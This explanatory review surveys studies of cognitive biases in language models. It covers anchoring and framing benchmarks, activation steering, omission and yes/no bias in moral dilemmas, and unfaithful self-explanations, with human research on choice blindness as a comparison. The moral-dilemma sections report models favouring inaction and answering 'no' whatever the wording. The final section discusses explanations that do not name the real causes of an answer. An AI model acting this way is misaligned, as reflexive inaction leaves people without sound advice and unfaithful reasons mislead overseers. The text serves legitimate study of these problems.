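Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues chose breadth over depth in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs*, testing 20 models for 30 biases in decisions that managers might face. Each test has two versions. For anchoring, one version asks what share of a budget a marketing manager should spend on promoting a new service. The other asks the same question, but first asks whether the manager intends to allocate more than 87%. That number is irrelevant, so an unbiased model should give the same answer both times. The researchers convert the difference into a score between −1 and 1, where zero means no shift and a positive score means a shift in the direction psychologists have found in people.

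Each of the 30 biases appeared in at least some of the models, but not always in the same direction as in people. Framing, in which the description of the same options changes the choice, averaged 0.41, and anchoring averaged 0.39. Eleven biases averaged within 0.1 of zero, and two were strongly reversed. People tend to leave things as they are (status quo bias), and investors tend to sell winning shares and hold on to losing ones (the disposition effect). The models tended to do the opposite in both cases, with averages of −0.42 and −0.69. A score near zero can also be misleading. The smallest Llama model appeared almost unbiased, but it failed to choose any option in a third of the tests.

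Knipper, Knipper and colleagues (2025), in *The Bias is in the Details*, tested 45 models for eight biases. They worked with psychologists to write 220 scenario templates. A program filled in names and numbers, and the researchers varied how much detail each prompt contained. From more than 2.8 million responses, they calculated how often each model's answers fitted a bias. The average across the eight biases ranged from 17.8% for OpenAI's o4-mini to 57.3% for the smallest of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models.

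These percentages are harder to interpret because the study has no neutral version of each question to compare them with. In one example, you enter a room, people start laughing, and the question is whether this is good, bad or neither. Knipper and colleagues count both "good" and "bad" as biased, so a model that picked at random would be scored as biased two thirds of the time. The high figures for very small models may partly reflect guessing.

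Some of the standards are also open to dispute. One example offers a choice between a sure 100 coins and a gamble with an 80% chance of winning 200 and a 20% chance of losing 50. The gamble is worth 0.8 × 200 − 0.2 × 50 = 150 coins on average, so Knipper and colleagues count taking the sure 100 as a bias. But someone who needs exactly 100 coins for the bus home has a good reason to take them, so whether the choice is biased depends on what the person values. This is harder to settle when the tests involve moral judgements.

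The two surveys agree that framing affects models strongly and that models are fairly resistant to availability bias, the tendency to judge something likely because an example comes easily to mind. They disagree about the effect of model size. Knipper and colleagues found that larger models gave fewer biased answers, with most of the improvement coming below 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Malberg and colleagues found no clear link between a model's bias and its size or general ability. If very small models guess, that could explain part of the disagreement.

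In Knipper and colleagues' tests, more detailed prompts cut the share of biased answers on availability from 28% to 13%, but raised it from 33% to 48% on overattribution, the habit of blaming someone's character for behaviour that circumstances could explain. Telling users to add more detail would therefore not reliably reduce bias.

### An attempt to subtract a bias

In *CogBias*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tried two ways of reducing biases. The first, adding warnings to the prompts, made three models much less prone to choosing whichever option came first but slightly worsened judgement biases such as anchoring.

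Their other method changes the model's internal processing. As a model works through a text, each of its layers produces long lists of numbers called activations. Huang and colleagues gave two models pairs of prompts that were alike except that one encouraged trust in a mental shortcut and the other warned against it. They averaged the activations for each kind of prompt and took the difference, which they call *v*. Then, while a model answered test questions, they changed its activations *h* to

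$$h' = h - \alpha v$$

where α sets the strength of the change. Their measure of biased answers fell by 26 to 32%.

Much of the improvement seems to come from disturbing the model's processing in general, rather than from removing a particular bias by subtracting *v*. In control experiments, random directions also reduced biased answers, and the learned directions did only 1.6% better. A direction learned from one group of biases worked almost as well on the other groups. In the Qwen model, the treatment for judgement biases lowered scores on tests of general ability by 19 percentage points, although Llama's scores barely fell.

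### Whether like errors have like causes

Huang and colleagues use the term "cognitive bias" only to describe how a model behaves. They expect the mechanisms behind that behaviour to differ from those in people, whose heuristics developed under evolutionary pressure and limited resources. If limits on time and attention cause human biases, then people should do better when they have longer to think and worse when they have to remember something else at the same time. Participants who took longer on Wason's card task did better, which fits this account, though they may simply have been more careful people.

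In *Embers of Autoregression* (2023), Thomas McCoy and colleagues proposed a different cause for models' errors. Language models first learn to predict text, so they expected the models to do better when the right answer is probable text, even on tasks where probability should make no difference. One of their tests used a simple cipher that shifts every letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet. GPT-4 decoded the message far more often when it was an ordinary sentence than when it was an unlikely sequence of words. The procedure is the same in both cases, and a person working letter by letter could follow it equally well. The team later tested OpenAI's o1, a model trained to reason before it answers. It did better overall but was still sensitive to how probable the text was.

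It is hard to tell from a syllogism why a person or a model accepts a believable conclusion. "Some students write essays" is easier to believe than "some students are professors", and it is probably also more likely to appear in text. A person might accept it to save effort, and a model might accept it because the sentence is probable. Lampinen and colleagues also raise the possibility of a common cause, that content effects emerge from simple learning on everyday data, which both people and models do.

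A language model sometimes gives the same wrong answer as most people but explains it differently. In the Monty Hall problem, a player picks one of three doors, one of which hides a car. The host, who knows where the car is, opens another door to reveal a goat and offers the player the chance to switch. Switching wins two times out of three, but most people think the two remaining doors are equally likely to hide the car. In Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi's study, an early Llama 2 model also answered that switching makes no difference, but its explanation stated that the player would lose by staying and win by switching. Someone who recorded only the final answer would have counted this as the usual human error.

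Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi gave seven models twelve such tasks, repeating each task ten times. In all seven, human-like errors were less common than other errors. GPT-3.5 made the most human-like errors, in 22% of its answers, but another 44% were wrong in other ways. GPT-4 made human-like errors in 4% of its answers and other errors in 15%. A model often changed its answer when the researchers repeated a question, so a single try could make it look either logical or confused.

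These models date from 2023, and the kinds of errors models make have changed as they improved. Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi describe a study by Thilo Hagendorff and colleagues that used puzzles with a tempting wrong answer. The smaller, older models mostly gave odd answers, larger ones gave the tempting answer as people do, and GPT-4 was mostly right. Human-like errors have lasted longer on other tasks. In Malberg and colleagues' tests, GPT-4o still responded strongly to framing and anchors.

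How closely models resemble people also depends on what researchers measure. In *Rationality Check! Benchmarking the Rationality of Large Language Models*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025) drew tests from six fields, including economics and game theory, and found that some of the models' responses were close to people's and others were very different. Models did better in concrete situations than in abstract ones, as people do. But groups of models cooperated more than groups of people, and the models in a group behaved more alike than the people did.

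### Models asked to predict biased people

A model that lacks a bias could still predict it in people. This would help in specifying values, because a system has to allow for people's errors when it interprets their choices. Pilli and Nallur (2026), in *Predicting Biased Human Decision-Making with Large Language Models in Conversational Settings*, tested whether models can predict people's biased decisions, along with the effect of mental load on people.

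The 1,648 participants talked to a chatbot. Some answered easy yes-or-no questions, for example about the music they liked. Others had to compare invented musicians whose details depended on one another. For example, the fourth musician gave as many shows as the second, who gave twice as many as the first. This group also had to remember the fourth musician's details. Everyone then made a choice on a different subject, such as whether to drive or take public transport. Only some people saw a reminder about the environment when making that choice.

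The reminder had a weak effect after the easy questions and a clear one after the hard ones. Cohen's *h*, which measures the gap between two percentages, rose from 0.23 (equivalent to 50% versus 61%) to 0.57 (50% versus 77%). Load also strengthened the framing effect in a choice between a safe and a risky plan, but not in a choice of restaurant with distances given in miles or minutes. It made no reliable difference to status quo bias, which people showed in two of three problems in both conditions. The idea that overloaded attention produces bias therefore fits some biases better than others, though Pilli and Nallur suspect that their status quo problems were too simple to reveal an effect.

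They then gave seven language models each participant's age, sex and similar details, along with the conversation up to the choice, and asked the models to answer as that person. GPT-4.1 predicted 63% of the individual transport choices with the conversation and 47% without it. It predicted 48% of the restaurant choices, no better than a coin toss. When the researchers replaced the participants' words with random text, the models' accuracy hardly changed. The models evidently relied on the structure of the conversation rather than on what the participants said.

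Predictions for groups were better, but they exaggerated the effects. With a neutral instruction, GPT-4.1 matched the human results on whether a bias was present in 9 of 12 comparisons, and in the other three it showed a bias that people had not. After the easy questions, the environmental reminder shifted GPT-4.1's choices by 2.22 and people's by 0.23 on the same scale. A shift of 2.22 is about the difference between 5% and 94%.

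Pilli and Nallur claim in their abstract that the models also reproduced the way load strengthens bias, but their detailed results give this only weak support. With a neutral instruction, the effect of the reminder on GPT-4.1 shrank after the harder conversation, whereas it had grown for people. It grew for GPT-4.1 only when the model was instructed to be highly susceptible to cognitive biases, and the model then showed biases that the human participants did not have. GPT-5, a newer model, tended to change in the opposite direction from people. With only six problems to compare, none of these overall patterns was statistically reliable. There is also reason to expect a difference, because a person has to remember the fourth musician, whereas a model still has the whole transcript in its input.

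*Large Language Models Assume People are More Rational than We Really are*, a 2024 paper by Ryan Liu and colleagues, found an error in the opposite direction. It compared models' predictions with a large set of choices people had made between gambles. The predictions followed the average payoff more closely than people's actual choices did. Such a model would predict that people take the gamble worth 150 coins on average, but many prefer the sure 100.

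This may be consistent with the exaggerated framing effects. Textbooks describe classic framing problems and how people respond to them, so a model can reproduce the well-known result and exaggerate it. A gamble with arbitrary numbers has no well-known result, so the model may fall back on calculation. In either case, a system that relied on the model's predictions would misinterpret people's choices.

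Liu and colleagues also found that people overestimate each other's rationality. When people and models inferred what someone wanted from that person's choices, their inferences agreed closely. This is another reason to be cautious about tests like Evans and colleagues' lunch experiment, since the program and the people may share a wrong assumption.

One remedy is to train a model on what people choose. Marcel Binz, Eric Schulz and colleagues did this with Centaur (2025), a Llama model trained further on a large collection of results from psychology experiments. They reported that it predicted the choices of new participants better than most of psychologists' specialised models. Critics, including the psychologist Jeffrey Bowers, replied that good predictions don't make it a model of the human mind. They said Centaur could recall far longer strings of digits than any ordinary person, which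 would mean it can imitate the results of a limited memory without having one.

### What matching answers leave open

The best-known test items have a weakness: their answers are public. Many books and websites explain the Monty Hall problem and the mistake people usually make. A model can repeat either the solution or the mistake from memory, so its answer wouldn't show how it reasons. Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi cite earlier work by Binz and Schulz in which GPT-3 did as well as people or better on classic tasks, but sometimes failed after small changes to the wording. New items, such as those by Lampinen and colleagues, reduce the problem. Malberg and colleagues' templates place old tests in new stories, though a model may still recognise the type of test.

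It is also unclear which of a model's answers should count. A person usually takes a test once, under one set of instructions, while researchers can give a model thousands of variants. In Malberg and colleagues' management scenarios, most models showed the reverse of status quo bias, clearly favouring change. In Pilli and Nallur's test about a job offer, GPT-4.1 showed a status quo effect of 2.78, compared with 0.46 for people. The two teams used different models, but since most of Malberg and colleagues' models leaned the same way, the difference in the tests probably matters too. A claim that language models have or lack this bias is therefore hard to interpret without the wording of the test.

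The human side of the comparison can be just as uncertain. Neither of the two large surveys compares its models with a human sample of its own. Both rely on earlier studies of people, and those results don't always replicate. An earlier study found that people's choice of restaurant depended on whether they saw the distance in miles or in minutes, but Pilli and Nallur's participants showed no reliable effect. GPT-4.1 showed a strong effect when told to be biased, so it would have seemed human if compared only with the earlier study, even though it differed from the people who took the same test.

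Even if people and language models behaved identically, that would not show what caused their behaviour. The reason is much the same as in Armstrong and Mindermann's work, where many combinations of wants and habits could explain any set of choices. Experiments can narrow the possibilities by changing something that should matter under only one explanation, such as the load on a person's memory or the probability of the text a model has to produce.

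It isn't always necessary to know why people and models make the same errors. For example, a company that wants people to check a model's work first needs to know whether they miss the errors the model makes, and it can find out by comparing their answers item by item. But the comparison holds only for the conditions of the test. At the end of a long shift, a checker may accept bad arguments that they would have caught in the morning, and a model may make mistakes because of an unusual phrasing that the checker barely notices.

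## Moral dilemmas given to people and to language models

Many moral dilemmas have no answer that everyone accepts, so researchers compare a language model's answers with people's to see whether it shares their values. They also compare the model's answers to differently worded versions of the same question to see whether it has a settled judgement.

### Doing nothing and answering "no"

Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025), in *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, first gave 22 dilemmas to a representative sample of 285 Americans and to several language models. The models either advised a person or answered in a person's place. Dolan (2025), in *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice*, identifies the models as GPT-4-turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1-Instruct.

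In thirteen of the dilemmas, a moral rule conflicted with the greater good, such as whether to allow medically assisted suicide. Utilitarians decide such cases by weighing the harms and benefits to everyone affected, while deontologists hold that some rules apply even when breaking them would do more good. The models usually recommended inaction, and did so more often than people did. Cheung and colleagues describe this as a stronger omission bias, the tendency to judge harm caused by acting as worse than equal harm caused by not acting. According to Dolan, the models tended to recommend inaction whether or not acting would have broken a moral rule.

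The other nine dilemmas set self-interest against the common good, such as whether to save water in a drought. The models were more altruistic than people, but a breakdown in 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For ‘Good’ Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No* suggests that a preference for inaction explains much of the difference. People chose the altruistic option about half the time, whether or not it required action. The models also chose it about half the time when it required action, but they chose it 99.25% of the time on average when it required none, as with staying in a job you hate that helps many people.

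Cheung and colleagues then reworded the dilemmas and gave them to 474 new participants and to the models. In an example from 404 Media, someone is on an important call when their roommate has a serious problem. The question can be whether they leave the call to help or whether they stay on it rather than help. Anyone who has made up their mind would answer "yes" to one version and "no" to the other. Most of the models were biased towards "no" in either wording, so rewording a question could reverse their advice. Omission bias can't explain this, because "no" means staying on the call in the first version and leaving it in the second.

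Both biases appeared again when 491 people and the models judged everyday dilemmas from a Reddit forum where users ask whether they have behaved badly. According to 404 Media, people's answers differed by 4.6 percentage points on average between the two forms of a question. For the four models, the difference ranged from 9.8 to 33.7 points.

To find out where the biases came from, Cheung and colleagues compared versions of Llama 3.1. The version trained as a chatbot showed both biases strongly, but the version trained only to predict text did not, and neither did Centaur, a version trained on psychology experiments. They conclude that the biases probably arise when developers train models to be good chatbots. 404 Media quotes their warning that the intuitions of laypeople and developers can be "a bad guide to moral AI".

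This is plausible, because preference training usually shows raters one conversation at a time. A cautious "no" may look sensible on its own, and a rater who never sees the answer to the reworded question can't notice the contradiction. Maximilian Maier, one of the researchers, told Dolan that developers need systematic tests for inconsistency as well as ratings of how good an answer seems. But the comparison covers one family of models and doesn't show which part of chatbot training is responsible. A model that has only learned to predict text may also answer such questions fairly erratically, and erratic answers can average out to no bias.

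### Whether omission bias is an error

Many people defend the distinction behind omission bias, though hardly anyone would defend letting the word "no" settle a moral question. The philosopher Philippa Foot observed in 1967 that we would let one patient die to share a scarce drug among five others, but would not kill one person to make a serum that saves five. One person dies and five live in both cases. Foot explained the difference by arguing that the duty not to harm people is stricter than the duty to help them.

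In 1975, James Rachels imagined two men who each want a young cousin dead for the inheritance. One drowns the boy in the bath. The other comes in to do the same, but sees the boy slip and go under, and watches him drown. Rachels argued that if the second man is no better than the first, the difference between killing and letting die does not matter in itself. Defenders of the distinction can answer that because the two men's motives are equally wicked, the example may hide a difference that shows up in other cases.

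*OMIT the Action* (Lee, Song and colleagues, 2026) tests for omission bias with 218 scenarios, each in two versions with the same possible outcomes. In one scenario, your car has badly injured a deer, and a friend knows how to kill it humanely. In the first version, the friend waits for your word, and the question is whether you will tell them to kill it. In the second, the friend is about to kill it, and the question is whether you will stop them. If the model answers "no" to both, the deer goes on suffering in the first version and dies quickly in the second. Lee and colleagues count this pair of answers as omission bias because the model recommends inaction whatever the outcome.

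A person with a consistent moral view could give the same pair of answers. Suppose someone counts harm they cause as *k* times as bad as harm they allow, and let *s* be the badness of the deer's suffering and *d* the badness of its death. They will ask the friend to kill the deer only if *s* is greater than *kd*, and stop the friend only if *d* is greater than *ks*. They will therefore answer "no" to both questions whenever

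$$\frac{d}{k} \le s \le kd$$

With *k* = 2 and *d* = 2, that covers any *s* from 1 to 4. With *k* = 1, the view that only outcomes matter, it covers only an exact tie. The test can detect that someone gives extra weight to harm they cause, but it can't show whether that weight is a mistake, which Foot and Rachels disagreed about. Lee and colleagues accept this and write that their measure doesn't rank action above inaction or the reverse.

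The defence explains some of the findings, such as reluctance to kill a deer or break a promise. It doesn't explain why a model would recommend letting a scheduled operation go ahead but not arranging the same operation for the same patient, an example Lee and colleagues use to show the danger. An operation that the patient wants and needs is not a harm in Foot's sense. The defence also doesn't explain why some models in Cheung and colleagues' work leaned towards inaction even when acting broke no rule, or why some almost always stayed in the unpleasant but useful job.

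Whether a model is biased depends on the standard used to judge it. Omission bias is an error by utilitarian standards, and in a model whose developers intend it to weigh only outcomes. If the standard is what the people it serves would endorse, a model that favours inaction much more than they do is misaligned with them, even if a respectable moral philosophy supports its choices. Copying the average person's answers isn't obviously right either, since some people may want to change their answer once they learn that it depended on which option was the default.

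Lee and colleagues tested eight models, some of them fairly old by late 2026. The share of scenarios in which a model answered "no" to both versions ranged from 6.3% for Gemini 2.0 Flash to 55% for Google's small Gemma 3 model. The larger model had the lower rate in each of three families, with a drop from 49.1% to 11.0% in the Llama family. These figures cover only hard scenarios. To select them, the researchers had a language model answer as five kinds of moral philosopher, such as a utilitarian or a Kantian, and kept the scenarios on which at least two consistently favoured opposite outcomes. The average rate was about 30% on these scenarios and 12% on the rest. This fits the calculation in the deer example, since giving extra weight to harm done decides only cases that are otherwise close.

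Apparent omission bias in models also fits a simpler explanation, that models tend to answer "no" when a case is difficult. "No" means inaction in both versions of every scenario, so a model that merely tended to answer "no" would score as having omission bias. A low score can also mislead. Gemini 2.0 Flash had the lowest rate of double "no" answers, but it answered "yes" to both versions in 22.7% of scenarios, which means it often intervened whatever the outcome.

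Simple instructions to reason before answering, or to state a moral principle and then apply it, somewhat reduced the average rate of double "no" answers. Instructions to give a tentative answer and then argue against it raised the rate, perhaps because models then produced reasons to keep their original "no". The instructions that helped also increased double "yes" answers, so part of the apparent improvement came from models defaulting to "yes" instead of "no".

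### Taking a yes-or-no answer apart

Response-form bias is a change in a model's answer caused by the wording, order or labels of the options rather than their content. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that relabelling two options from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" affected models' answers, and concluded that earlier findings about models' moral judgements did not hold. *Comparing AI and human moral reasoning* gave ChatGPT and Claude Sonnet exactly the wording, options and rating scales that people had seen. Using the same form for both makes the comparison direct, but leaves in any response-form bias the models have.

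In *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, Haonan Huang (2026) set out to measure and remove the effect of the question's form. He gave 20 dilemmas, nearly all using Cheung and colleagues' story texts, to ten models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Each dilemma offers one option that a cost–benefit calculation favours and another that follows a moral rule. He ran the models with different reasoning settings, for a total of 23 configurations and about 1.35 million trials.

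Call the course that the calculation favours X. The model answers "Do you approve X?" in some trials and "Do you oppose X?" in others, and the two prompts are identical apart from the verb. Let *p*₊ be the probability that the model sides with X when that takes a "yes", and *p*₋ the probability that it sides with X when that takes a "no". Then

$$z = p_+ + p_- - 1, \qquad b = p_+ - p_-$$

The value *z* estimates the model's stance, from −1 (always against X) to 1 (always for it), and *b* measures how much the form of the question affects the answer. If a model says "yes" to the approval question 90% of the time and "no" to the opposition question 30% of the time, then *z* = 0.9 + 0.3 − 1 = 0.2 and *b* = 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6. The model leans slightly towards X but has a strong tendency to say "yes". It would seem strongly in favour of X to someone who asked only the approval question, and mostly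 against X to someone who asked only the opposition question. A model that sided with X 60% of the time on both questions would have the same *z* of 0.2 but a *b* of zero.

A large *b* is not enough to identify its cause. When a prompt ends "yes or no", a model could be responding to the word "yes", to its position before "no", or to the fact that it affirms whatever the question asked.

Huang separates place from word by also printing the options as "no or yes". Write *d*₁ for the value of *b* when "yes" comes first and *d*₂ for its value when "no" comes first. Then

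$$b_{\text{word}} = \frac{d_1 + d_2}{2}, \qquad b_{\text{position}} = \frac{d_1 - d_2}{2}$$

A pull towards the word survives the change of order, while a pull towards a place on the page changes sign.

But in these prompts the word "yes" always affirms, so another set replaces "yes" and "no" with letters. In some prompts "A" means yes and "B" means no, and in others the meanings are swapped. Varying the verb, the meaning of the letters and their order gives eight versions. Averaging over them cancels any bias toward a letter or position. Huang calls any remaining tendency to affirm, whether the question is about approving or opposing, verdict attachment.

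### Two models with different problems

The results for three models with reasoning switched off, or set to none, show how much an ordinary check can miss. A negative number means the model leaned towards "no" or towards the option printed last. The apparent bias is the bias a checker would measure by asking both questions with "yes" printed first.

| Model | Apparent bias | Word | Position | Verdict attachment |
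|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −0.91 | −0.70 | −0.21 | +0.04 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −0.74 | −0.40 | −0.33 | +0.03 |
| GPT-5.6-Luna | −0.08 | −0.03 | −0.05 | +0.42 |

Sonnet 4.5 had an apparent bias of −0.91, almost as large as the scale allows, which means it answered "no" at least 91% of the time on average, both when asked whether it approved of a course of action and when asked whether it opposed it. Almost all of this bias came from the word "no" and its position. When letters replaced "yes" and "no", the model had no measurable tendency to accept or reject, so it would be wrong to read its original answers as moral caution.

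GPT-5.6-Luna, an OpenAI model, would have easily passed the same check because its apparent bias was indistinguishable from zero. But when it answered with letters, it tended to affirm both that it approved of a course of action and that it opposed it, and its verdict attachment was the largest in the study. Oddly, this didn't appear in the ordinary yes-or-no prompts, where "yes" also affirms. Two explanations fit the numbers in the table. A tendency to say "no" could have cancelled a tendency to affirm, or the instruction to translate an answer into a letter could have changed how the model responded.

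Luna's tendency to affirm persisted when other symbols replaced the letters A and B, and at all three reasoning settings. It ranged from +0.16 to +0.42, and the statistical interval excluded zero in all 15 cases. The tendency depended much more on the verb. When Huang replaced the whole question, so that one version asked about X and the other about the alternative, the tendency shrank to between +0.07 and +0.13, and the intervals included zero. The +0.42 therefore applies to prompts that swap "approve" for "oppose" and does not show a general tendency to agree.

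Every configuration had at least one pull that was statistically distinguishable from zero. Some of these will be due to chance, since Huang didn't adjust the intervals for the number of measurements, but the largest are far too big to be explained that way. The pulls followed no simple trend by model size or release date. Not all later models share the "no" bias that Cheung and colleagues found. Anthropic's Sonnet 5, for example, had a slight pull towards the word "yes" and a verdict attachment of about +0.3. The 1.35 million trials don't make up for the small number of dilemmas. The main comparison used only 18, because some models refused to answer two others about a vet.

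Allowing models to reason reduced the most obvious biases. Sonnet 4.5's apparent bias moved 0.70 closer to zero. Luna's apparent bias did not change, but its verdict attachment fell by about half, from +0.42 to +0.22, an improvement the ordinary check would have missed. However, models don't always write reasoning when it is requested. At the low setting, Sonnet 5 wrote none in 99.1% of trials.

### Why close cases are the most fragile

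The form of a question can decide the answer only if the model's judgement doesn't. Huang describes this with a curve of the same family as the model of noisy human choice:

$$p_{\pm} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta \pm m)/s}}$$

Here *θ* is the model's stance on the dilemma, *m* is the strength of the pull from the form, and *s* measures how gradually the answer changes as the stance does. With *m* = 0.2 and *s* = 0.2, a model that is exactly undecided (*θ* = 0) sides with X 73% of the time in one form and 27% in the other, a gap of 46 points. A model that strongly favours X (*θ* = 0.8) sides with it 99% and 95% of the time. The pull is equally strong in both cases, but the gap in the second is only 4 points because the model already sides with X almost every time.

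A model can therefore look robust because the test contains no dilemmas on which it is close to undecided. This is part of why Google's Gemini 3 Flash seemed unbiased. Only three dilemmas were near its tipping point, and it had two large pulls in opposite directions. The evidence for OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini was stronger, because it was close to undecided on 17 of the 18 dilemmas and the estimated pull of the word was still nearly zero. Sonnet 4.5 was close to undecided on all 18, and the word had an enormous pull on it. These two models show that being close to undecided lets a bias change a model's answers but doesn't cause the bias.

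### Asking without "yes" and "no"

For the curve, Huang needed an estimate of the model's stance that didn't come from yes-or-no answers, so he asked the model for ratings, such as how morally acceptable X is from 0 to 10. He varied the scale, its direction and the wording. He also asked about X and its alternative separately, and put each question in a new conversation so that the model couldn't match its earlier replies. He rescaled the ratings to run from 0 to 1 and defined the stance as the average acceptability of X minus that of the alternative.

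These ratings were much steadier than the yes-or-no answers. On a scale from −1 to 1, a model's estimated stance typically varied by about 0.14 between equivalent forms and by 0.21 in the worst configuration, while pulls in the yes-or-no questions reached 0.9. Most of the remaining variation came from changes in wording, and very little came from the choice between a 10-point and a 100-point scale.

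Huang also asked models to say in their own words what they would do, without answering "yes", "no" or with a letter. Another language model then read each answer and recorded which course of action the answer chose, if any. This method works only if models don't avoid the question, and 97.5% of about 23,000 answers committed to a course. Two judge models from different companies agreed on 99.3% of the answers they both classified. All their disagreements were about whether an answer had committed to a course.

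The free-text answers ranked the dilemmas much as the ratings did, with a median correlation of 0.87, and they agreed equally well with *z*. This is good evidence that most of these models have a fairly stable stance even though their answers are unstable. It is weaker evidence about their values in general, because the dilemmas are well known and may have appeared in the models' training data, and because a stable stance can still be one that few people would accept.

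### When the answer ought to change

A good adviser pays attention to who will get hurt, but not to whether "yes" comes before "no". In *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, Sauter and Schirmer (2026) studied changes to a dilemma's content. In one scenario, a gang has taken hostages and only killing its leader will save them. They varied such scenarios by spelling out the benefits of breaking a moral rule, describing the victims' suffering vividly, or making the victims the decision-maker's family. They averaged the results over three wordings, both orders of the options and ten repetitions to keep the form of the question from distorting them.

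In the original scenarios, 19 of 22 models usually kept the rule. Added context moved nearly all of them towards breaking it, mostly by 5 to 15 percentage points. Models that kept the rule firmly in the original scenarios moved about as far as the others.

A survey of 132 people on 20 of the scenarios found shifts of similar size but with different causes. People shifted most when the victims were close to them (12.2 points), then when the suffering was vivid (10.5), and least when the text spelled out the benefits (8.3). Most models shifted most in response to the benefits. GPT-4o-mini gave the same kind of verdict as people on 65% of the original scenarios, the best match among the models shown in the main comparison. An older Mistral-based model matched people on only 35%, but its shifts in response to emotional detail were closer to people's than GPT-4o-mini's were. These rankings are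 rough because there were so few scenarios and participants, but they give a reason to doubt that agreement on a fixed set of dilemmas will hold when the details change.

Whether a model should respond to family ties as people do is another question of values. Sauter and Schirmer suggest that a legal assistant may need to ignore family ties, while a personal assistant may need to respect them. They could raise or lower a model's sensitivity to these ties by changing its internal activations, but a developer still has to decide how sensitive it should be. Their method is related to the one the *CogBias* team used on judgement biases.

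### What one yes-or-no question can reveal

Huang's two formulas show exactly what a checker measures by asking one question many times. Adding them gives

$$2p_+ - 1 = z + b$$

The left side is the stance that the checker would infer from the approval question alone, which equals the true stance plus the whole pull. For the model with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.3, the checker would infer 0.8, of which 0.2 is the true stance and 0.6 is the pull of the question's form. More repetitions would make the estimate of 0.8 more precise but no closer to 0.2, just as more comparisons from raters who favour long answers don't remove that bias from the inferred reward.

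A single answer is even weaker evidence of a model's stance, and how weak depends on the answer. For example, a model might answer "no" to "Do you approve?" 95% of the time when it is against a course of action and 80% of the time when it is in favour. A "no" is then almost no evidence, because it is only about 1.2 times as likely from a model that is against the course as from one that favours it. A "yes" is four times as likely from a model in favour. An answer that goes against a model's tendency is worth taking seriously, but the checker must have measured that tendency beforehand.

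Asking the opposite question as well takes little effort and would have revealed the problem in Sonnet 4.5's answers. It would not have been enough for Luna, where the checker also needed neutral labels. When the aim is to learn a model's judgement, asking for ratings or free text avoids much of this work.

The aim may instead be to predict what an automated system will do. If a company's content filter always sends a model the same yes-or-no question and acts on the answer, the bias from the question's format affects which posts are removed. Correcting for that bias in an analysis doesn't change those removals, so the company would have to change the question's format. Huang suggests letting the model state its decision in words, having a second model record it, and sending the 1 or 2% of answers without a clear decision to a person who can decide.

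## Whether people and AI systems can report how they reached an answer

A checker who gets a "no" from a model can ask it why. The model usually gives a moral reason, and the checker has to decide whether that reason influenced the answer. The order of the options can also influence it, and if the model reported that it said "no" because that option was printed last, the checker wouldn't need to test eight versions of the question to find out. An explanation is faithful if it names the factors that produced the answer. An unfaithful explanation can still be a good argument, so it can be hard to detect.

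People also misreport their own reasons, and psychologists found ways to show this long before there were language models.

### Stockings, detergents and job applicants

Nisbett and Wilson (1977, *Telling More Than We Can Know*) asked 52 passers-by in a shop which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. People chose the right-most pair almost four times as often as the left-most, but nobody gave its position as a reason. When the interviewer suggested that position might have affected their choice, virtually everyone denied it.

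In another of their studies, students memorised pairs of words such as "ocean" and "moon" and later had to name a detergent. Across eight such tests, memorising the words raised the rate of the expected answer (here, Tide) from 10% to 20%. When asked to explain their answers, the students almost never mentioned the word pairs, though nearly all could still recall them. They said that Tide was the best-known brand, or that their mother used it.

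Nisbett and Wilson proposed that people explain a choice by asking themselves what would plausibly cause it, rather than by looking back at how they made it. For example, someone may say they chose a pair of stockings for its knit when its place on the table influenced them, because place doesn't seem like a plausible reason to like stockings. On this account, people are sometimes right about their reasons, but only when the true cause happens to be a plausible one.

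In one experiment, participants read a job application and rated the applicant, while the researchers varied details such as her academic record and whether she had spilled coffee at the interview. Participants then reported how much each detail had affected their ratings. Their reports were very accurate for ratings of her intelligence, with a correlation of 0.94 with the true effects, but for ratings of how much they liked her, the correlation was −0.31. Other people, who had not read the application and only guessed how such details would affect someone, were about as accurate as the participants for both ratings. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that an accurate report is not evidence of self-knowledge if an outsider could have produced it.

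They acknowledged that they had chosen situations in which they expected people to be wrong, and that some shoppers may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking silly. A student who said her mother's detergent influenced her answer may also have been right that it mattered more than the word pair. The studies show that people often miss particular influences when asked afterwards, but not that they have no insight at all.

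### Explaining a choice one did not make

The stocking study shows that position influenced shoppers as a group, but not which shoppers gave a false reason. *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome* (Johansson, Hall and colleagues, 2005) describes an experiment that could identify individuals who did. The experimenters showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face was more attractive. In three of the 15 rounds, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the photograph the participant had rejected, and asked why they had chosen it.

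Participants immediately noticed only 13% of the 354 swaps. Including swaps they later claimed to have noticed, the figure was at most 26%. Many explained their choice by citing features that only the face in their hand had, such as dark hair when they had picked a blonde. A few cited features that only the original face had, such as a smile. Independent raters found explanations of swapped choices as confident, detailed and emotional as those of real ones. The researchers called the effect choice blindness.

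Participants may have noticed more swaps than they reported. Johansson told the BPS Research Digest that interviews afterwards had ruled out fear of speaking up as the reason for their silence. In *Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children*, however, about 10% of adolescents pointed out a swap during the task, and more than half claimed afterwards that they had noticed one.

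In *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025) tested this on a computer, without a card trick to convince people that the picture they were shown must be the one they had chosen. People who chose between colour photographs pointed out 56% of the swaps as they happened. When asked later which rounds had been swapped, they correctly identified 83% of the swaps they hadn't pointed out. Their pupils, which widen with surprise, also widened on swaps they hadn't reported at the time. Ten of the 41 participants never objected, and nine of these had assumed the wrong pictures were part of the experiment. Eight of the ten said they had made up reasons for the picture in front of them.

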